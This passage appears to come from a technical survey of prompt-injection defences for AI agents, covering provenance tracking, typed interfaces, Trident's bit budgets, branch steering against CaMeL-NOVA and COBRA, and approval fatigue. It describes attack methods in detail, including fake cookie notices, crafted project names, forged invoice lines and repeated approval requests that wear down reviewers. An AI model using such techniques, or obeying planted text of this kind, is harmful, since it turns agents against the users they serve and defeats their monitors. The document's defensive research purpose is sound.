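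If nothing matches, the text may still have influenced which action the agent chose. NeuroTaint then gives a judge model the original history and a copy in which a neutral placeholder replaces the source's text, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. This resembles a paired-run test, but NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent, so the answer is only the judge's prediction.

NeuroTaint tracks text through memory by storing a label with each saved item and restoring the label when the agent retrieves the item. If an attacker's note enters memory on Monday and leads the agent to cc the attacker on emails on Thursday, the label still identifies the original source.

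Cai and colleagues tested this on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real connection. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini. Their baseline for comparison was a detector modelled on FIDES that relied mainly on whether a path existed from an untrusted source to a risky tool.

| What connects the source to the action | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES-style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
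| The added code | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| Copied fragments | 45 | 100% | 80% |
| Rewritten text, including text from memory | 85 | 88% | 47% |
| One passage of a long document | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| Influence on the choice of action | 40 | 93% | 43% |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 connections and raised 16 false alarms. The FIDES-style detector found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, which is little better than guessing. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence it looks for. FIDES is meant to block risky calls, not to explain them afterwards.

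With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the intended connections. Part of the drop probably came from the agent ignoring the planted text, which left no connection to find. The labels described what each scenario was meant to cause, so the figure doesn't distinguish those cases from real misses.

NeuroTaint is less suited to residual channels such as order and length. Text comparison can't detect them, and replacing a whole tool result doesn't show which field mattered. Removing one source at a time also fails if several sources would each have been enough to influence the model. In the mail example, an attacker could give all three messages the same misleading property, so removing any one would change nothing. A paired-run test that alters all three rows together would reveal the effect.

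### Judgement manipulation

Many tests would miss an attack that contains no instruction. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note from the University of Illinois, points out that most evaluations check only whether the agent carried out an injected instruction and whether its response was still useful. An agent can pass both checks and still choose the wrong supplier.

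Qu and colleagues call this *judgement manipulation*. One of their examples is a shopping agent that misjudges a product because of carefully written reviews. The agent is doing what the user asked, and it has to read the reviews to do it. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as giving full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but none against judgement manipulation. They rate filters as giving partial protection, because filters can remove a manipulation that contains an explicit instruction. These ratings come from analysing the designs, not from experiments.

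The paired-run test fits this problem well. The tester adds a detail that shouldn't affect the right answer and measures how often the decision changes. A tool's position in a list is a clear example. It doesn't indicate the tool's quality, but it strongly affected which of two identically described tools the models Wang tested chose.

Other details are harder to classify. A claim that a product won an award is irrelevant if it is false but may be useful if it is true, and the agent often can't check. The tester therefore has to decide in advance what the right answer is. For the mail agent, the tester could ask the user whether a message with an archive attached should come before one with a PDF. If the user says yes, the agent is correct to change its order, even though a sender can exploit this.

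### Does training close these channels?

AI companies train their models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and the results have improved quickly. In the 2026 competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the organizers replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

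Newer models do better still. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports, citing Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, that fewer than 1% of attacks transferred from the competition platform work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Attackers in the competition could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while a stranger sending an email usually knows much less.

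In the same competition, attackers still broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, a much larger share than 0.5%. Successes on every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Attacks that worked on Opus also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so an attack developed against the strongest model may work against many agents.

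Replaying old attacks doesn't measure resistance to new ones. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated method for finding attacks, cites earlier tests of twelve defences. Most of the defences had stopped nearly all attacks in the originally reported results, but most failed more than 90% of the time once the attacker adapted to them.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated this kind of search with a group of 16 AI agents. The agents proposed attacks, saw how close each came to succeeding, and shared notes and their best attempts. They could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the model made a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

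| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Resistance rose sharply from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon, but even Argon failed in 34 of 100 scenarios. The strength of the attacker mattered as much as the number of attempts. With three weaker Gemini models as attackers, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. The usual calculation for zero successes in 100 puts an upper limit of about 3% on the attacker's success rate, yet a stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios with the same number of attempts. Attackers can also learn from one target to the next. When the software saved successful strategies between scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's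 resistance fell to 5%.

These figures don't predict how often real attacks would do damage. The target actions were mostly harmless, so models had less reason to refuse than they would with dangerous requests. Google also switched off the defences that normally surround its models. A real attacker would rarely get hundreds of scored attempts against someone else's agent, but could practise on a copy. The test included no Claude or GPT models.

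Some researchers conclude that security shouldn't depend on the model at all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the surrounding system. Willison (2025) makes a similar point about defences that work 99% of the time. Databases can fully prevent the equivalent attack by sending commands and data separately, and Willison argues that no database would be safe if this fix worked only 99% of the time.

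The comparison with databases holds for injected commands but not for judgement. A shopping agent has to decide whether to believe a product review, which a database doesn't need to do to store one. Separating commands from data therefore can't guarantee that the agent decides well, though better training may still help it do so.

The evidence that training protects against residual channels is indirect, because the attackers in the competition and the swarm tests could write free text. The strongest attacking model was especially good at making its tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. An attachment name might have room for a short version of that trick, but a choice among eight attachment types doesn't. A model that resists injected instructions may also still be open to other kinds of influence. In tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 agents almost never obeyed injected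 commands but accepted about half of the forged data. A developer who relies on training to make a planner ignore order, length or file type would need to test those fields with paired runs and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

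## Setting a limit on what the planner learns

Training can make a planner less likely to misuse what it reads. A developer can also limit what it reads by giving it a *typed interface* to untrusted text. The planner sends a query, and the quarantined model may return only a value of a declared type, such as a yes or no or one item from a fixed list. Ordinary software rejects anything else. An attacker who takes over the quarantined model can choose which allowed value it returns but cannot send the planner free-form text. The attacker's remaining influence depends on how many values each type allows and how many queries the planner sends.

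### Questions with typed answers

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, allow four types of value: integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They call the method *type-directed privilege separation* and argue that none of these types can contain a command, because a command needs free text. The developer decides in advance what the quarantined model extracts, and any free text stays behind a handle. Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way and compared each with an undefended version.

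| Agent | What the planner learns from untrusted text | Tasks completed, undefended and defended | Attack success, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | two integer scores per review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | a list of proposed time slots | 90%, 91% | 63%, 0% |
| Bug fixing | a file number and line numbers | 49.7%, 14.6% | 94.3%, 0% |

The shopping agent uses the median of each score, so a few hostile reviews have little effect. However, an attacker who writes most of the reviews can still control the result. The bug-fixing agent lost most of its usefulness because a line number shows where a bug is but not what is wrong.

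FIDES lets the planner choose the type for each question. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, create a calendar event. The planner works as follows:

1. It fetches the emails and receives handles.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request and reads the yes or no.
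3. If the answer is yes, it asks for the event details, which arrive behind another handle.
4. It passes that handle to the calendar tool.

The planner learns one bit, although the sender still controls the event's details. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so their results don't measure how well this part of FIDES works.

Nikolić and colleagues built web agents in which the planner names a masked part of the page, asks any question about it and picks the type of the answer. They tested the agents with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ten websites they had built. Half of the 100 tasks required information from the masked text. In both halves, the agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking added more to the cost when the agent had to ask questions, but it made about 15%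 of all tasks cheaper, which Nikolić and colleagues attribute to less clutter on the page.

They also ran 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a platform for managing code. Masked agents completed most of them but couldn't answer questions such as what feature an issue requests, because the answer is text. When the planner could request text that the user had to approve first, the agents did as well as undefended ones. That option reopens a free-text channel, so the user has to notice any planted instruction.

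Each question about a masked item goes to the quarantined model in a fresh context, so a hostile review can change only the answer about itself. The same precaution would help the mail agent. Suppose the planner asks, for each of the 20 messages, which of five folders it belongs in. If the quarantined model reads one message at a time, the three hostile messages control three answers, or 7.0 bits. If it reads all 20 together, one hostile message could affect every answer, and the limit rises to 46.4 bits.

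### Integers, dates and lists without limits

Declaring a type does not by itself set a useful limit, because some types allow an enormous number of values.

| Declared type | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of eight listed items | 3 bits |
| A day within the next year | 8.5 bits |
| Any day from year 1 to year 9999 | 21.8 bits |
| The same, with the time to the microsecond | 58.1 bits |
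| A 64-bit integer | 64 bits |
| An integer of up to 100 digits | 332 bits |

A decimal number stored in 64 bits can carry almost as much information as a 64-bit integer. A 100-digit integer can encode about 50 keyboard characters. A planner would have to decode the digits to find a message, and it normally has no reason to. Jacob and colleagues are therefore probably right that numbers rarely work as injected commands, but this depends on how the model behaves. The planner might also react to a number without decoding it, for example by treating every amount above some threshold as urgent.

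Lists raise the total further. The meeting scheduler works with 63 hourly slots, from 8am to 5pm, seven days a week. One slot carries 6 bits, but a list that may contain any combination of slots carries 63 bits.

Restricting each field to fewer possible values solves much of this problem. A price in whole dollars from 0 to 5,000 carries 12.3 bits, while a choice between "low", "medium" and "high" carries 1.6. A meeting date within the next two weeks carries 3.8 bits. The planner loses precision, but the system can store the exact value and give the planner a handle to pass to the tool that needs it.

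Even narrow answers add up. A planner that asks a yes-or-no question about each of 200 reviews can receive 200 bits. Type-directed privilege separation, FIDES and the masking system limit each answer but don't keep a running total, so they don't limit how much the planner learns over the whole task.

### Limiting text by length

A developer could instead allow free text but keep it short. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) pairs a model that reads untrusted text with one that acts. Before each action, the reading model can send the acting model a short hint, limited to 100 characters in most tests. With GPT-5.2, this agent fixed 62.5% of bugs on a test set with planted attacks, about the same as an undefended agent. The typed bug-fixing agent fixed 14.6% on a similar set with an older model, so some of the difference may come from the model.

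A hint of 100 keyboard characters can carry 657 bits, and the agent can receive one at every step. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of security. The attacks in their main test all failed, but an attack adapted to the design succeeded in 11 of 232 runs (4.7%). The attacker could always make the reading model copy out a malicious hint, so security depended on the acting model's resistance and on a detector, which let such hints through in 57 runs. None of the 11 successful attacks worked again in five reruns each, which suggests that chance played a large part, but an attacker who can retry may still succeed by chance. Raising the length limit let the agent complete more tasks but also let more attacks succeed.

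### Trident's control fields and payload fields

*Trident*, published in November 2026, adds the running total. In its main example, Jane, the user's manager, has forwarded the user an email from a caterer with an invoice and some requests. The user asks the agent to deal with these and pay from the team account. The agent can't plan this task in advance because the email determines what it has to do.

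Trident uses three models. The planner chooses actions, and the quarantined model reads the email. A third model uses only trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool definitions, to write rules about which tool calls the agent may make. It writes the initial rules before any model reads the email. A *reference monitor*, which is ordinary software, checks everything the three models produce.

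Every answer from the quarantined model consists of two kinds of field. A *control field* has a finite set of allowed values, and the planner may read the selected value. A *payload field* can hold anything else, such as an amount, an email address or a drafted reply, and the planner gets only a handle that hides the field's contents and length. The monitor counts each control field toward the limit according to its number of allowed values.

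| What the planner requests | What it sees | Charge in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no check | the answer | 1 |
| One of k categories | the category | log₂ k |
| One of n candidates | the candidate or "none" | log₂(n + 1) |
| A count up to N | a number from 0 to N | log₂(N + 1) |
| Extracted details | handles | 0 |
| A piece of writing | a handle | 0 |
| A form with several questions | control fields and handles | the sum for its control fields |

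### Two budgets

An administrator sets two limits for each task. The *influence budget*, β, covers control fields. The *feedback budget*, σ, covers learning whether a question or tool call succeeded, which uses one bit if the result might depend on hidden data. The first read of Jane's email uses no bits because the agent may make that call regardless of what the email contains.

The monitor reserves part of the budget for each question or call before it looks at the hidden data, and deducts the same amount whatever the answer is. Otherwise the remaining budget, which the planner can see, would reveal something about the answer. If too little remains to report whether a question or call succeeded, the monitor doesn't carry it out and returns a fixed notice instead.

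The length of a list, its order and the presence of optional fields can also depend on what an attacker wrote. The monitor either hides these details or includes every alternative the planner could see when it calculates influence. In an example run from *Trident*, the number of records in the reply to a payment depended on hidden values. Showing that number added 6 bits, more than half of the run's 10.8 bits of influence. If hidden data could put 20 rows in any order, showing that order would add log₂ 20! ≈ 61 bits, which a fixed order avoids.

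If a tool searches the text of messages, an attacker's words can affect which messages it finds. The number of results and the selection of messages therefore both count toward the limit before the monitor shows even the messages' trusted fields. Anything the agent wrote during an earlier task is treated as untrusted at the start of the next one, so any influence it carries over also counts toward the limit.

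### The invoice form

For the caterer's email, the planner sends a form with two control fields. One asks whether the email contains an invoice, and the other asks which of three vendors on file sent it. The answers have 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations, so the form costs

log₂ 6 = 1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.58 bits

of influence, plus one bit of feedback for whether the form succeeded. The amount and a drafted reply come back behind handles. If the planner saw the amount in whole dollars up to 5,000, there would be 30,006 combinations, or 14.9 bits.

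An attacker who adds a line claiming that the vendor's bank details have changed could make the quarantined model give a false answer, but neither control field can hold an account number. The agent's rules allow payment only to an account from the vendor's own record and limit the payment to $5,000. A false answer could therefore send money to the wrong vendor, but not to an account named in the email. The attacker can also change the amount, up to that limit. The six combinations don't distinguish between amounts, because the observable trace leaves out the contents of handles.

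### Why the bound holds

For fixed trusted inputs, random numbers and user decisions, *Trident* proves that

number of traces the attacker can select ≤ 2^(β + σ).

Like the proof of noninterference, this one compares two runs that differ only in what the attacker does:

1. Until the first charged reply, the planner sees the same things in both runs and makes the same proposals. Free replies match because they depend only on trusted inputs, the fixed random numbers and what the planner has already seen.
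2. At the first charged reply, both runs have the same set of possible replies and the same charge. If the actual replies match, the runs continue identically until the next charged reply. By induction, the sequence of charged replies determines the whole trace.
3. The possible sequences form a tree in which no path costs more than β + σ bits. By the counting argument for reads that depend on earlier answers, it has at most 2^(β + σ) ends.

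With β = 3 and σ = 2, the limit is 32 traces. If the planner sends the invoice form and then pays only if there is an invoice, the tree has just 10 ends. The form can fail (1 end), report no invoice and name any of the three vendors (3 ends), or report an invoice from one of the three vendors, and the payment then succeeds or fails (6 ends). When both budgets are zero, the agent satisfies noninterference.

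The designers proved this in Lean for a mathematical model of the monitor. They verified only selected parts of the actual program.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee doesn't require any of the three models to behave well, but it does depend on the system around them:

- Each model sees only its declared context, so the planner can't observe timing, text lengths or private logs.
- Every tool call goes through the monitor, and tools correctly declare what they read and change.
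- The storage software tracks which values depend on untrusted data and treats anything of unknown origin as untrusted.
- The administrator's policy stays fixed, and the user and the approval screen are trustworthy.
- Tool calls run one at a time, and every call that the monitor allows succeeds.

Real tools sometimes fail. If an outsider can cause a mail server error that reaches the planner, the developer has to count that error toward the limit too.

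Tools must also report trusted metadata accurately, such as the sender that a mail server recorded. Accuracy alone is not enough, because this metadata reaches the planner without counting against either budget. *Trident* defines a trusted value as one that an attacker cannot influence at all. A sender can influence even an accurately recorded arrival time by choosing when to send the message. If an administrator marks arrival times as trusted because the server assigns them, each message lets its sender pass up to 16.4 uncounted bits to the planner.

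The payment example shows how easily this could happen. The planner received six past transactions with their accounts, amounts and dates, and none of this data counted against the limit. If such a list includes incoming payments, anyone who sends the user money can add a row and choose its amount. The bound is therefore reliable only if the inventory of fields it is based on is complete.

### Results against other defences

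Most AgentDojo tasks don't require an agent to change its plan after reading untrusted text. The researchers therefore built ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on the text that contains the attack. They used older models because the strongest ones resist the benchmark's attacks without any defence. The table gives results for the two models they tested with every defence. The attack success rates assume that the user approves every request.

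| Defence | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, GPT-4.1 | Attack success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 55.7% | 33.1% | 7.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| FIDES with user approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
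| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped almost every attack but completed few tasks. In nearly half of CaMeL's runs with GPT-4.1, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. Progent updates its policy as tool results arrive, so an attacker's text can lead it to permit more.

FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in 90% of those runs its planner read free text derived from untrusted data, and from then on the user's review was the only check. Trident's planner never received raw untrusted text, and even a call that the user approves must comply with the administrator's policy.

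No ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident with any of the four models tested, assuming users reject every approval request that shows the attacker's call. This is the best case, since real users sometimes approve requests without reading them. Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and between 5.7% and 8.8% of its requests showed the attacker's call. An attack designed against Trident raised the success rate with GPT-4.1 to 10.0% when the user approved everything. It presented the attacker's value as a correction to the action the user had requested.

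Hiding text from the planner seems to have caused few failures. The researchers examined 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed hidden text. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. However, a ReplanInject run using GPT-4.1 cost 3.8 times as much with Trident as with Progent.

The budgets did not affect these results because the researchers set them too high for any run to reach. The security came from hiding text, the policies and user review. The experiments show that the rest of the design works, but they don't test whether a budget low enough for runs to reach would stop attacks.

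### Setting a budget from clean runs

*Trident* reports that the median ReplanInject run would have used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Budgets of 19 and 5 bits would allow up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) traces, and budgets of 26 and 10 bits would allow up to 2³⁶ (about 69 billion).

The researchers then replayed the recorded runs with both budgets capped at 32 bits. A run that exceeded either cap counted as a failure, and an attack counted as stopped if the run exceeded a cap before the attacker's call. With GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and attack success with every request approved fell from 4.1% to 3.1%. With the other three models, attack success fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%, and the share of tasks completed fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. These are estimates, because a planner shown a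 smaller budget might send fewer questions.

An administrator can choose budgets by measuring ordinary use:

1. Run the agent on typical tasks with no attacks, with the budgets set too high to matter.
2. Record the influence and feedback charges of every run that completes its task.
3. Set each budget at the 95th percentile of its charges, so that about one successful run in 20 would have exceeded it.

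On ReplanInject, the influence budget was between 39 and 88 bits for the four models, and the feedback budget was between 10 and 23 bits. Replaying the attacked runs under these limits reduced task completion by 1 to 5 percentage points and attack success by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

Budgets chosen this way interfere little with normal work, but they are far too large for exhaustive testing. Even the smallest, 39 and 10 bits, allow more than 500 trillion traces. The budgets also apply to a single task, so an attacker who can try again on another task gets a new allowance. Agents working on the same task should share one pair of budgets, as they do in Trident's multi-agent version, because otherwise the total would grow with every agent added.

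The bit count also overstates an attacker's influence when most of the untrusted text is harmless. If the mail agent files 20 messages into five folders and the attacker wrote only three of them, the monitor still counts 46.4 bits for all 20 answers because it can't identify which three.

A developer who wants a smaller limit has to change the questions. If the user only needs to know which message is most urgent, the planner can ask for an answer that names one of the 20 messages or "none", which adds 4.4 bits to the limit. If the planner asks nothing else and gets one bit of feedback, there are at most 42 possible traces, and a tester can inspect all of them.

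## Limiting what a permitted answer can trigger

A tight budget in a system like Trident doesn't limit harm by itself, because a single yes or no can decide whether a supplier gets paid. A developer also needs to limit what the agent may do after each answer.

### Branch steering

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) identified branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents normally look at the screen before every click. In their adaptation, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes a complete program, with a branch for each situation it expects, before any model sees the screen. A quarantined vision model then describes the screen and finds buttons, and its answers determine which branches run.

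On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, these programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, of which 24 depended on a model's answer. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged fewer than two such branches. If each of the 24 is a yes-or-no choice that comes up at most once, the answers can select among up to 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million.

In one demonstration, the attacker places an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Programs for visiting websites routinely include a step to find and dismiss such notices, so the attacker doesn't need to add any step to the program. The vision model returns the advertisement's position, the agent clicks it, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

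Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false answers with additional models. A check against the page's code caught 6 of 10 fake notices but raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. A check that also used the screenshot caught 5 of 10 notices of a harder type and raised false alarms on 3 of 17 tasks. Neither check caught an advertisement whose pixels the researchers had altered to make the vision model click the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it.

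The possible damage depends on what the program already contains. One false answer is enough to open a malicious site. According to Foerster and colleagues, stealing money requires at least two consistent false answers, such as one about the recipient field and one about the confirmation button, in a task that already includes a payment. A conditional payment can be easier to trigger. If the user says to pay a supplier once the goods arrive, one false "yes" releases the money early, although it still goes to the right supplier.

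### Selection hijacking

In *selection hijacking*, an outsider crafts one item in a list so that the agent picks it instead of the one the user meant. Nikolić and colleagues searched for such attacks on their masked GitLab agent by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play an attacker who controls every answer from the quarantined model. Most of the attacks it found only made the agent fail its task, but two threatened security.

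In one of them, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the masked project names, so it goes down the list, asks the quarantined model whether each project has that name, and stops at the first yes. If the attacker's project comes before the real one and its name tricks the model into answering yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. The system allows at most five questions about each masked item, but this attack needs only one.

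Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. This helps only if the real project is among the candidates. If it is on the next page, the attacker's project may produce the only yes. When the name must match exactly, ordinary code can compare the names instead of a model. It should also compare the projects' owners, because an attacker can create a project called "dotfiles" too.

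### Results on STEER-Bench

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measures how often branch steering works. Its benchmark, STEER-Bench, has 101 tasks in nine areas, including bank transfers, warehouse orders and medication doses. Some tasks come in several versions, for a total of 199 attacks.

Existing computer-use agents could run 74 of these. The attack succeeded in 67 of the 74 (90.5%) against a standard agent that chooses each action after looking at the screen, and in 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA. Hiding the screen from the planner therefore gave almost no protection against this kind of attack. Both agents read the screen with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, and the attack might succeed less often against a stronger one.

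### How COBRA limits each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues also designed a defence, COBRA, which keeps the branching program but limits what each branch may do:

1. The planner writes the program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If the request leaves out an important value, such as a delivery address, COBRA asks the user for it.
2. Ordinary code lists the program's branches. The planner then specifies which destinations, operations and values each branch permits. At this point, no model has read any untrusted data from the run.
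3. The program starts, and the vision model's answers select branches. Limits on an outer branch also apply to the branches inside it, and a branch's permissions end when the program leaves it.
4. Software checks every outgoing web request and MCP call against the current branch's limits.

The software checks requests rather than clicks because the same click can open a preview on one page and send a payment on another. If a branch permits a price of $40 and the request contains $80, the software blocks the request, regardless of the vision model's output.

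None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of benign utility and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 of the 199 succeeded. But the researchers built the attacks around COBRA's own protections, so the result may not extend to other kinds of attack.

COBRA does less well than a standard agent on ordinary tasks. On OSWorld-MCP, a set of 361 computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as a standard agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute such losses to the difficulty of planning for screens that the planner hasn't seen.

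The limits also depend on a model's judgement. The planner's limits matched the user's actual authorization in 28 of the 30 cases the researchers checked. One of the other two sets of limits blocked a legitimate operation, and the other permitted an unauthorized one.

COBRA needs an approved description of a site's operations to set detailed limits, and few websites publish one. Without it, COBRA restricts only which sites the agent may contact. On the WASP benchmark, 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded without such descriptions and failed with them. COBRA could not stop two further attacks because they depended on the meaning of text in a permitted comment.

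### False conditions and repeated requests

COBRA does not check whether a branch condition is true. Suppose the user asks the agent to buy a lamp if it costs at most $50, and a fake price in a customer review leads the vision model to return $40. If the checkout request contains the real price, COBRA can block the purchase. If the request contains only the item number, the agent buys the lamp at whatever the shop charges.

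COBRA should ask the user before starting when the planner notices that the user's permission depends on something only an untrusted page can show. The researchers did not establish how reliably it does this. In a test where values such as an address were missing, it asked in 20 of 22 cases.

COBRA also doesn't count how often the agent makes a permitted request. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the program may treat the timeout as a failure and pay again through the website. COBRA permits both requests because each is within the limits. Zingrillo and colleagues did not test how often such repeats occur. An outsider who can delay the confirmation might cause a repeat payment deliberately.

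### Ranking answers by their worst result

A developer can combine a limit on bits with limits on consequences:

1. List the actions that each answer can select, including later ones that depend on it.
2. Rank the actions by the worst result that the rules permit. A payment tool with a $5,000 limit ranks as a $5,000 loss, even if most bills are for $200.
3. For the worst actions, require either evidence that no outsider can change or the user's approval.
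4. Cap how often each action can run, both per task and over longer periods.

Suppose the mail agent can also manage a calendar and pay bills. Its planner asks four yes-or-no questions about a message, and each answer carries 1 bit.

| Question | Action after "yes" | Worst permitted result | Added limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a newsletter? | move it to a folder | user overlooks an urgent message | daily list of moved messages |
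| Does it request a meeting? | add a calendar event | strangers fill the calendar | three events a day |
| Is it spam? | delete it | user loses an important message | keep it in the trash for 30 days |
| Does it contain a bill? | pay up to $5,000 | agent pays a false bill | matching order in the user's records, or the user's approval; one payment a day |

If action i can run at most nᵢ times and each run can cost at most cᵢ, then

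total loss ≤ Σ nᵢcᵢ.

This bound holds however badly the models behave, as long as the software enforces both limits. The software should count attempted payments rather than confirmed ones, because a payment whose confirmation is lost would otherwise go uncounted. One $5,000 payment a day still allows a loss of $150,000 over 30 days, so the developer may also want a monthly limit.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) scores tools on a ten-point scale. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7 and changing a configuration 9. The scores don't depend on content, so writing a false report scores 3 like writing any other file, even if someone makes an expensive decision based on it.

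In the simulation, asking a reviewer about only the most severe actions added nothing to a strict set of fixed rules, because the rules already blocked every unauthorized action of that severity. Extending review to milder actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the average harm done by a fully compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26 points. This suggests that developers should rank the actions that their fixed rules still permit. However, the simulated reviewer followed a formula, and real people may behave differently.

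### The burden of approvals

People stop reading approval requests if they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users choose because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

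One remedy is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. The protection then depends on whether someone configured the sandbox correctly.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, count the approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. FIDES, which asked only when an action failed a policy check, needed about 19. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by telling the planner about the policies so it can avoid violating them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while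 FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each action, so an email listing ten chores takes one decision instead of ten. But a planted eleventh chore could then run without another request. A developer could let an endorsement cover milder actions and still require separate approval for the worst ones. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would stop malicious actions, so their results show how many requests users would get but not how well users would answer them.

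### Requests that mislead without lying

Forged evidence can make an approval request false, but a request can also mislead when every word is true. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

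They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
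| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version states in plain words that the attachment came from raw invoice data and links to the steps that show this. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organizing those facts is uncertain, because the adjusted reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People who rarely see an attack may also be less alert than these volunteers.

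An attacker who can trigger repeated requests is more likely to get one approved. If each unsafe request independently had a 24.2% chance of approval, at least one of three would be approved 56% of the time. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a reviewer who caught 90% of bad requests and never tired still let a severe action through in 92.6% of runs when there were no fixed rules. Automatically refusing requests after a set number limits the attacker's attempts, but an attacker could use up the allowance and block the user's own task.

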